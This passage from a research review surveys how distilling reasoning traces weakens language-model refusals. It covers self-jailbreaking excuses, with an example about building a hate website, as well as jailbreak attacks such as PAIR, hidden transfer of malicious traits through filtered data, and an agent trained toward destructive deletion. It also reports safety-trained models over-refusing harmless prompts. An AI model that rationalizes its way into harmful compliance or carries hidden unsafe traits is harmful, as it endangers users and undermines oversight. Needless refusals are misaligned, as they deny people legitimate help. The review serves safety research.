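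At the last token of a harmful prompt, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than its parent, mainly in the later layers. The model had not yet started reasoning, so this supports a general rise in compliance. The perceived-harm score at the same token was unreliable. In both models, harmful prompts scored as safe when Yong and Bach computed the direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they used prompt tokens. During a trace, however, both versions of the score fell at the excuses, so changes in the score are more reliable than its absolute levels.

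### One trace, sentence by sentence

In the study's main example, a user asks s1.1-7B how to create a website promoting white supremacy. The model's 26-sentence trace begins by restating the task and breaking it into parts, much as a mathematics trace would. In the sixth sentence, the model writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and in the seventh it suggests a mock website for educational purposes. It then guesses that the user is curious or writing a story and, after reminders to be careful, that the user is a student of extremism or is making a parody. The resulting plan is to give general information with warnings. In its answer, the model describes the project as illegal and unethical but still provides steps.

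Yong and Bach computed both projections before and after each sentence. As the excuses accumulated, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose.

Scores might drift this way in any long trace, so they added a control. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they stopped the model and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. Over 102 hand-annotated cases, the average changes were:

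| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse itself therefore shifts the scores. The table doesn't show how often the rewriting turned a harmful answer into a refusal, which is the effect that matters for safety. But a separate test suggests that the excuses can change behavior. Adding self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful prompts also got past the refusals of Qwen, Gemma and Llama assistants that had no reasoning training.

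### What steering shows about cause

Steering changes the activations directly. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to each layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Yong and Bach steered s1.1-7B toward perceived harmfulness immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5, meaning they gave an outline with some specific details. The model refused more often as the steering strength $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.35. Steering away from compliance also produced more refusals.

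So s1.1-7B can still refuse after it has written an excuse. Steering doesn't prove that the model originally complied because it perceived less harm, since a strong enough push toward "harmful" might produce a refusal whatever the cause. Excuses alone also don't guarantee compliance. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples added, its compliance score was lower, and about 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking even though the model refused in them. This suggests that an excuse works mainly on a model already inclined to comply.

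### Does the trace make the decision?

The Qwen3 models offer a more direct test, because users can turn thinking on or off without changing any parameters. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.8% to 15.7% for the 8B model and from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32B model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found smaller increases on other prompts, from 1.7 percentage points for the 8B model, which could be chance, to 9.1 percentage points for the 1.7B model.

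Forgetting alone can't explain a difference between two runs of the same parameters. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that writing a trace suppresses safety the model otherwise has. But the format may account for part of the difference. In Qwen3-4B with thinking off, Yan and colleagues found attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) that focus on the empty space where the trace would go. Disabling them weakened the internal signal for refusal.

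Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) propose instead, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, that the trace mostly rationalizes a decision the model has already made. In four open-weight reasoning models, a linear probe trained on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also cut traces off at various points and sampled eight answers from each fragment. The eight answers usually agreed even when the fragment was only the first 20% of the trace. In Yong and Bach's example, the first excuse comes about a quarter of the way through, when the outcome would usually already be settled.

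The two accounts could both be right if the trace changes the outcome only in borderline cases. Ri and colleagues found that turning thinking on changed the majority outcome for between 3% and 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and that three of the four models tended to become more compliant. An effect limited to borderline cases would fit the modest gaps in the Qwen3 tests, but most of the much larger rise in the s1.1 models would then have to come from changes made by training that take effect before the trace begins.

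### What the student forgets

Yong and Bach argue that forgetting doesn't explain the weaker refusals, because their models still recognize harm. But this rules out only one kind of forgetting. A model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but lose the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight assistants. The training data were harmless instructions, code, grade-school mathematics and medical questions, without long reasoning traces. They fitted probes for harmfulness on each original assistant, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well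 as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change came a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins. There, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation it kept. None of these models wrote a trace, so a model can carry the information that a request is harmful and still comply without self-jailbreaking. Cao and colleagues' measurements fit a loss of refusal and a rise in compliance equally well, and at this level the two may be the same change.

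Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found a similar split after training on 10,000 distilled reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests before the training and 20.3% after it, while the 7B version went from 13.3% to 25.3%. A probe for harmful requests remained 98% accurate, but a probe for whether the model would refuse or comply did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

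They did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-14B or in small Gemma and Mistral Ministral models. Their definition requires safety to fall while reasoning holds up, so a model that got worse at both would not count. Gemma's safety results were also mixed. Even so, the effect is less universal than Yong and Bach suggest.

Yan and colleagues suggest that mathematics training weakens refusal because the two compete for the same neurons. When they set the neurons most associated with refusal to zero, harmful answers rose by 13.3 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. Their measure of the overlap correlated strongly with the loss of safety in Qwen3-4B (0.89 over eight checkpoints) but weakly in Phi-3.5-Mini (0.30), so shared neurons are probably only part of the cause.

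### Harmless problems with and without traces

Training on short solutions usually weakens refusals less than training on long traces, which suggests that the subject matter isn't the cause. In the study by Cao and colleagues, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with short worked answers, substantially weakened refusals in only one of the eight assistants.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on about 20,000 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces to models trained on the same problems with only the final worked solutions. Safety fell much more with the traces, and the trained models produced familiar excuses such as "for educational purposes". However, the starting models were base models, which had few trained refusals to lose. The examples with traces were also much longer, and length alone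 might change a model more.

To control for length, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit long GSM8K solutions into two versions, one with mental shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and one without. All eight models they tested gave harmful answers more often after training on the version with shortcuts. Five gave them less often after training on the version without, although Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose by 29 points. In another control, the model only had to copy text from the same problems, and the rate of harmful answers barely changed (−0.05 points, compared with +5.27 with reasoning). The style of reasoning in a harmless trace therefore appears to matter, which supports the habit explanation.

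### Models trained only with RL

If models trained only with RL also lose their refusals, imitation can't be necessary for that loss, because these models have no teacher's traces to imitate. Yong and Bach list two, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, and both self-jailbreak. But Yong and Bach note in a footnote that Nemotron was trained from an R1 student, so it had already learned from R1's traces. UniReason did learn without a teacher, starting from a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, according to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which introduced it. UniReason therefore shows that a model can produce self-jailbreaking excuses without copying a teacher's traces, but it doesn't show that RL removed any refusals.

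Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers, and concluded that this kind of training preserves safety. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.8 after SFT on reasoning traces. Part of the fall comes from a mathematics model that answered most harmful requests to begin with. The results for models that started as assistants look different. These are the rates on 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset:

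| Starting assistant | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The 32B model's increase after RL is too large to be explained by chance on 1,000 prompts. A model can therefore lose some safety without imitating a teacher, but SFT on traces did three to seven times as much damage to the same parent. The runs also used different problems and amounts of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

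Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for RL's milder effect. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of taking reasoning path $r$ on prompt $x$, $g_x(r)$ the path's chance of earning the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible model under this objective has

$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\,\exp\big(g_x(r)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

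where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. RL makes successful paths more likely, and if success is unrelated to safety, average safety stays the same. But the formula treats each prompt separately, as if training on algebra could leave the response to a request about fraud untouched. In a real model, both depend on the same parameters, and that is how the problem arises in the first place.

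A student can lose its refusals without training on harmful text or copying its teacher's excuses, so screening the traces for dangerous content would not have protected s1.1. A rise in ASR after training on R1's mathematics also does not show that R1's weak refusals passed to the student. Long traces still seem to be a particularly damaging form of harmless data, and the experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest that developers should check the kind of reasoning in traces as well as their subject matter.

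## Attempts to pass on safety through traces

Developers can try to protect a student model's refusals by adding traces in which a model considers a harmful request and turns it down, since screening mathematics traces for dangerous content doesn't protect them. Researchers call these added traces safety reasoning data. If a student can learn to refuse by imitation, as it learns mathematics, training on them should make it safer. In experiments with between 10 and about 40,000 examples, some students refused almost perfectly, while others became less safe than before.

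### Fifty refusals among a thousand problems

In the simplest test, Yong and Bach added 50 random examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 traces used for s1.1 and retrained the same parent model. STAR-1 is a public set of 1,000 traces in which a model identifies the policy a request violates and then refuses. The resulting model, SAFE-S1.1-7B, had an ASR of 4.9% on StrongREJECT, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. Its scores in mathematics and graduate-level science did not drop. The two models' training differed only in the 50 examples, so the examples almost certainly account for the lower ASR.

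SAFE-S1.1-7B was weaker against disguised requests. Its ASR was 14–17% under three jailbreak techniques and 19.7% on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. Twenty times as much data hardly helped a Llama 8B model, whose ASR on WildJailbreak was 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with all of STAR-1. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data should include adversarial prompts as well as direct ones.

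It is less clear that any safety passed from a teacher to the student. The parent's ASR was already below 5%, and SAFE-S1.1-7B ended up at roughly the same level. The 50 examples may only have preserved the parent's own refusals against the weakening effect of the other traces.

### Fifteen thousand refusals from a teacher that often complies

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tried to make models already distilled from R1 safer. They first gave R1 detailed safety policies, but it sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a less restricted category, much as self-jailbreaking models generate justifications for complying. Because R1 often fulfils harmful requests despite noting the risk in its trace, they then instructed it to refuse clearly whenever it found an obvious risk. They discarded responses without an explicit refusal and kept 15,000 traces, 10,000 for direct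 harmful requests and 5,000 for jailbreak prompts.

One pass of training on this data made all five students much safer. On StrongREJECT, scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the 32B student's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests. Under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt based on the model's replies, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that reasoning did not suffer, and the average over their five general benchmarks rose for four of the five students. But one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by one or two points for four students and rose only for the 14B student.

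The larger drawback was that the students refused more harmless requests. On questions that only sound dangerous, the 7B student's rate of full refusal rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, and the 32B student's from 4.8% to 18.8%. The team calls this a slight increase, which is hard to accept for the 7B model. Every prompt in the training set was harmful, so a student could fit the data perfectly by refusing every request.

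### Traces that hesitate

R1's refusals are much less effective as training data when R1 isn't told to refuse. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's responses under its default prompt. They kept 1,000 that a safety classifier had approved, trace included, and added 100 harmless questions with answers. Training on this set lowered PAIR's ASR only from 76% to 63%, averaged over three R1 students and Qwen3-14B.

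They found a likely reason in the approved traces, about two thirds of which showed "weak vacillation". In these traces, the model rejects the core request, such as bomb instructions, but still considers playing the character in the jailbreak prompt. The classifier passed them because they contain nothing harmful. The team then trained the 7B student on sets of 250 traces. Removing every other risky pattern did not lower the attack success rate, but removing the vacillating traces as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

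Filtering this strictly would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the team instead changed R1's prompt, instructing it to refuse at once, without considering other ways to help, even when the request was framed as fiction. The table averages the published results for the four models. Each attack success rate (ASR) is based on only 50 questions per model.

| Safety data | PAIR ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning average |
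|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| R1, default prompt | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| R1, RealSafe instruction | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| R1, instruction against hesitation | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harm categories | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Fixed refusal, no trace | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

The 63% and 13% results therefore come from the same teacher, R1, prompted in two different ways, so R1's own disposition can't explain the improvement. The students didn't need long reasoning either, since short traces from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, worked as well as R1's long ones. Leaving the trace out entirely, however, lowered the 32B student's score on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 52.2%.

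The 100 harmless questions also mattered. Without them, the 7B student refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts.

### Safe refusals that make a student less safe

The clearest case of inversion comes from training on refusals without traces. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models to refuse unsafe prompts in many languages, as OpenAI's o1-mini does. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its answers. They then tested each student on 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages, of which only four languages appeared in the training data. The teacher's attack success rate on this test was 3.1%.

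| Student | Parent's ASR | After all o1-mini answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Gemma's attack success rate rose by 16.6 points. Repeating the training with other random seeds, or updating all the parameters instead of a small added set, produced nearly as large an increase. Qwen's smaller rise was also statistically significant, but Llama's was not. In three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the rate rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The training data contained only a safe teacher's answers to unsafe prompts, so mathematics traces could not have caused these increases.

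Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes. One is "boundary" answers, which are harmless but discuss sensitive material instead of declining. Examples include answers about controversial history, careful responses to an unsafe role-play, and replies to multiple-choice questions about which response is safe. A judge model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. A student that imitates the boundary answers may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the teacher's judgment about where to stop.

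Training on the simple refusals alone lowered the ASR of Llama and Qwen below that of their parents. The smaller dataset might have done less damage, but size can't explain why these two became safer than their parents. Gemma remained worse than its parent, so the boundary answers are only part of the cause. The team also suggests that distillation amplified o1-mini's rare failures, but did not test this separately. They call forgetting the most significant cause, citing a drop of 5 to 8 points on GSM8K. But training on the simple refusals caused a similar drop, even in the two students that became safer.

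Some of the increase may also reflect better language skills rather than weaker refusals. Before training, Qwen gave invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Afterwards it gave fewer invalid replies and more unsafe ones, so some of its earlier safety came from its poor Swahili.

A second inversion involves actual reasoning traces. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained Qwen3 models on SafeChain, a safety dataset with traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model. They also trained the same models on responses the students had written themselves to SafeChain's prompts, by a method described below. These are the rates of harmful answers on StrongREJECT:

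| Student | Before | After SafeChain | After its own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% | 72.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 0.3% |

Both datasets used the same prompts, so the responses must account for most of the difference. SafeChain did lower the rate a little on WildJailbreak, and it lowered StrongREJECT rates for R1's students, which started between 54% and 82%. Moderately safe data might have this effect, making an unsafe student safer and a safe one less safe. Lee and colleagues don't single out the rise or test this explanation.

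### A safer teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested whether better teachers produce safer students. In deliberative alignment, a teacher model reads a written safety policy along with each prompt, reasons about both and answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student on the trace and answer, so that the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Pathmanathan and Huang used seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as teachers and six assistants as students, and removed responses that a safety classifier rejected.

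The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. Further training with RL didn't close the gap. Removing unsafe responses probably weakens the link between the teacher's safety and the student's, since a less safe teacher's unsafe responses never reach the student. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation*, which uses a related method, found that the student's safety score on BeaverTails fell from 77.8% to 55.7% when the teacher had five epochs of safety training instead of two. The paper attributes the drop to the teacher's less varied responses.

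The choice of teacher had a clearer effect on usefulness. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained for safety on traces from the 1.5B model distilled from R1, it lost 48–57% of its general performance, measured on GSM8K and a broad knowledge test. The larger model apparently copied the weak teacher's reasoning along with its refusals. A developer who picks a small teacher to save money may end up with a less capable model.

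Pathmanathan and Huang also found that students keep some of their old behavior after the safety training. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many students that had failed on a single try gave safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers tended to be closer to what the student would have written before the safety training, measured by the same kind of KL divergence that Kini and colleagues used for drift.

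They turned this into a safeguard by choosing, from the eight answers, the one for which the model's activations before and after training differed most. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28–35% on three benchmarks, but performance fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and by 11.4% on the knowledge test. The safeguard also requires generating eight answers for every prompt, and anyone who downloads the model can skip it.

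### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage the reasoning that the developer wanted from the traces in the first place. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before safety training, $\theta$ the parameters after it, and $J_r$ the model's reasoning performance. The change is

$$\Delta_r(\theta;\theta_0) = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

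and a negative value is the safety tax.

Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same short trace and a refusal, while their SafeChain sample has long traces.

| Model | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (parent) | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
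| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than its parent. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points but left the rate of harmful answers almost twice the parent's. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

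Later results make that look too pessimistic. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for five passes over the data. RealSafe-R1 was trained at a tenth of that rate for a single pass and lost little reasoning ability. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also chose the lower rate, after finding that rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and above clearly hurt reasoning in the 7B student. Part of the safety tax may therefore come from using too high a learning rate or too many passes.

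Huang and colleagues suggested another cause, a mismatch between the style of the safety traces and the student's own. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of R1's 32B student on a science benchmark by only 1 point, but lowered s1.1-32B's by 7. R1's student already wrote in a style similar to SafeChain's traces, so it had less to change. This explanation is plausible because tokens that a student would rarely write add the most to the SFT loss. A refusal in another model's style may therefore force large updates to parameters that the student also uses for mathematics.

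### Rewriting the traces in the student's style

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having the student rewrite the safety data before training on it. Their method, DGR, instructs the student to put the reasoning in each external trace into its own words, and to do the same for the answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, they use the original instead.

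They compared ordinary SFT and DGR on s1.1-7B, whose reasoning average was 57.8% and whose safety average was 38.3% (higher is safer).

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, ordinary SFT | Reasoning, DGR | Safety, ordinary SFT | Safety, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

DGR recovered most of the loss on DirectRefusal but only 3.4 points on STAR-1. Reasoning stayed well below its starting level in all three cases. Rewriting also turns DirectRefusal's single stock trace into hundreds of different ones, so the added variety may explain part of the gain.

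Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples from zero to 100% while keeping the total number of DirectRefusal examples at 600. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's mathematics answers became more like those of the original s1.1-7B. An earlier run with what appears to be the same 600 unrewritten examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% rather than 29.0%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, though rewriting clearly raised accuracy.

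Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to restore most refusals. Training on ten from STAR-1 raised the safety average from 38.3% to 98.2%. A model could hardly learn a whole safety policy from ten traces, so they conclude that such data mainly activate knowledge the model already has. But the training also made the model overcautious. It answered only 30.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while s1.1-7B had answered all of them.

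### Letting the student write its own refusals

A student that already has the knowledge may not need a teacher. Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, a method that puts an instruction before each harmful prompt telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The student writes a trace and an answer, and a separate classifier discards unsafe ones. The student also answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Lee and colleagues then train it on all the approved responses, leaving the instruction out of the harmful prompts.

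Their theoretical argument measures how far a set of training responses lies from the student's existing behavior. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the student's distribution restricted to accepted responses. For any distribution $r$ of accepted responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

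The first term is the unavoidable distance created by accepting only safe responses. It is about 1.6 if the classifier accepts 20% of the student's responses, for example. The second term is the extra distance added by using text from another source, and it is zero only when the training responses follow $p^+$. ThinkSafe reaches zero on the harmless prompts but not necessarily on the harmful ones, because the refusal instruction changes how the student writes. The formula measures only distance, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a student trained on closer text will reason better.

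ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6% and raised its average reasoning score from 74.5% to 77.2%, though its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 0.8% to 2.8%. On the Llama 8B model distilled from R1, STAR-1 improved safety more than ThinkSafe did, but it lowered the reasoning score by about 3 points, while ThinkSafe barely lowered it.

Another experiment separated the effect of style from that of size. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by R1's 1.5B student, a model of similar size from a different family, and Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. But a mismatch in style doesn't always do harm. STAR-1's traces were also much harder for Qwen3-1.7B to predict than its own, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 7.35 against 1.55, yet training on them left its reasoning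 average unchanged. The quality of the reasoning probably matters too, as it did for Pathmanathan and Huang's 14B student.

Another approach is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. This can correct mistakes the student makes that might never appear in text the teacher wrote. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses this method to pass safety from a model trained on safety data from the start to an ordinary one of the same size. *EOPSA* (2026) limits the corrections to the tokens that matter most for safety, to protect reasoning. Both need the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who has only the text from a commercial API can't use them.

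### When safety transfers, and who would bother

A student model can learn to refuse harmful requests from traces, but training on a teacher model's mathematics traces does not automatically pass on the teacher's safety. The data need to include harmful requests, some of them disguised, with firm refusals, and enough harmless prompts to keep the student from refusing everything. *Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a teacher's caution can pass through correct science answers that contain no harmful requests. The student keeps more of its reasoning ability when the training makes only small changes to the model and uses text similar to the student's own.

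The student's earlier training may matter more than the teacher's. R1 could supply good refusals despite its own weak safety, and ThinkSafe worked without an outside teacher. Most of these methods therefore seem to have worked more by reviving or preserving the student's existing refusals than by transferring new ones. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may fail on base models, which have no safety training to revive. R1's students improved even though most started from base models, so the pretraining data or R1's traces may have supplied enough knowledge.

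A developer who wants only capability can meet these conditions at little direct cost. STAR-1 is free, and Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors for each safety run. Most of the work is in testing, since a badly chosen dataset can lower reasoning scores by 30 points or make a model refuse most harmless questions that sound dangerous. The possible gain in capability is too small and inconsistent to justify that work for such a developer. ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score by 2.7 points but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's by 0.5.

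Mathematics and coding benchmarks also don't reward refusals, so the incentive to add safety data has to come from elsewhere, such as customers, regulators or the developer's own concern about misuse. Yong and Bach found that adding 50 safety examples removed most of the damage in their test, and they criticize developers of open reasoning models for training on reasoning alone.

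## Experiments that plant a trait in the teacher

Safety reasoning data include the refusals they are meant to teach. A student can also acquire a teacher's tendency from text that doesn't visibly show it. This is hidden trait transfer, which most papers call subliminal learning. To study it, researchers give a teacher a tendency they choose. They then know what to look for in the student and can compare that student with one whose teacher never had the tendency. Comparisons of released models, such as R1's students and their parents, have neither advantage.

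*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats part of the original experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues. The researchers use a system prompt to tell the teacher, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues random number sequences, and a filter discards any output that isn't correctly formatted numbers. The researchers train a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these sequences without the system prompt. They train a control student on sequences from the same model with no planted preference, then ask both students for their favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues also used code and reasoning traces as the unrelated data, and misalignment as the trait.

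The effect can be large. When van der Weijden and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for Donald Trump over other politicians, its student named Trump in about 78% of completions, compared with about 0.06% for the control student, a Qwen2.5-7B model. But students of teachers given a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

### Why a shared starting point should matter

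Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever the topic, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

The argument is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Both models start from the parameters $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student by

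$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two movements is

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the fine-tuning changed the teacher's outputs on that prompt. This is true whatever the prompt is about. The SFT loss adds a weighting inside the square, but the average over the teacher's samples still can't be negative. If the student starts from different parameters, its derivatives no longer match the teacher's, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

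Experiments mostly support this. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 instructions unrelated to spelling. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting score of a student built on the same Qwen model from 27.3% to 44.1%, while its control scored 26.6%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it learned the task easily when trained on it directly. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted malicious behavior in teachers from three model families. A Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time after training on number sequences from the malicious Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4% of the time after training on sequences from the Llama or Gemma teacher.

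Traits may be able to pass from teacher to student even without a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, and *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites a case in which a fine-tuned teacher's bias passed to a student from a different model family. Still, R1 and its students have different base models, so hidden transfer is an unlikely explanation for the students' safety scores. It is more plausible when a company distills its own models, or when a developer trains one Qwen model on traces from another.

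The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined the later steps using a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to copy only the teacher outputs that did not represent any digit. Throughout training, the gradient for copying the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for acquiring its trait, and this alignment contributed to the trait's transfer.

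The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning changed the teacher's parameters. In many of the animal experiments, the trait comes from a system prompt, so the teacher and student start with identical parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training gives the student a similar vector.

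### An agent that prefers to delete

A fondness for owls is harmless. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a dangerous habit in agents, which are models that act through tools such as commands for reading or deleting files. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action, until it deleted in more than 80% of relevant cases.
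2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and generating reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that matched one of 25 word patterns, such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe", or that named a destructive tool.
4. A student trained on the remaining plans. Its prompts still listed the destructive tools, but no plan used them.
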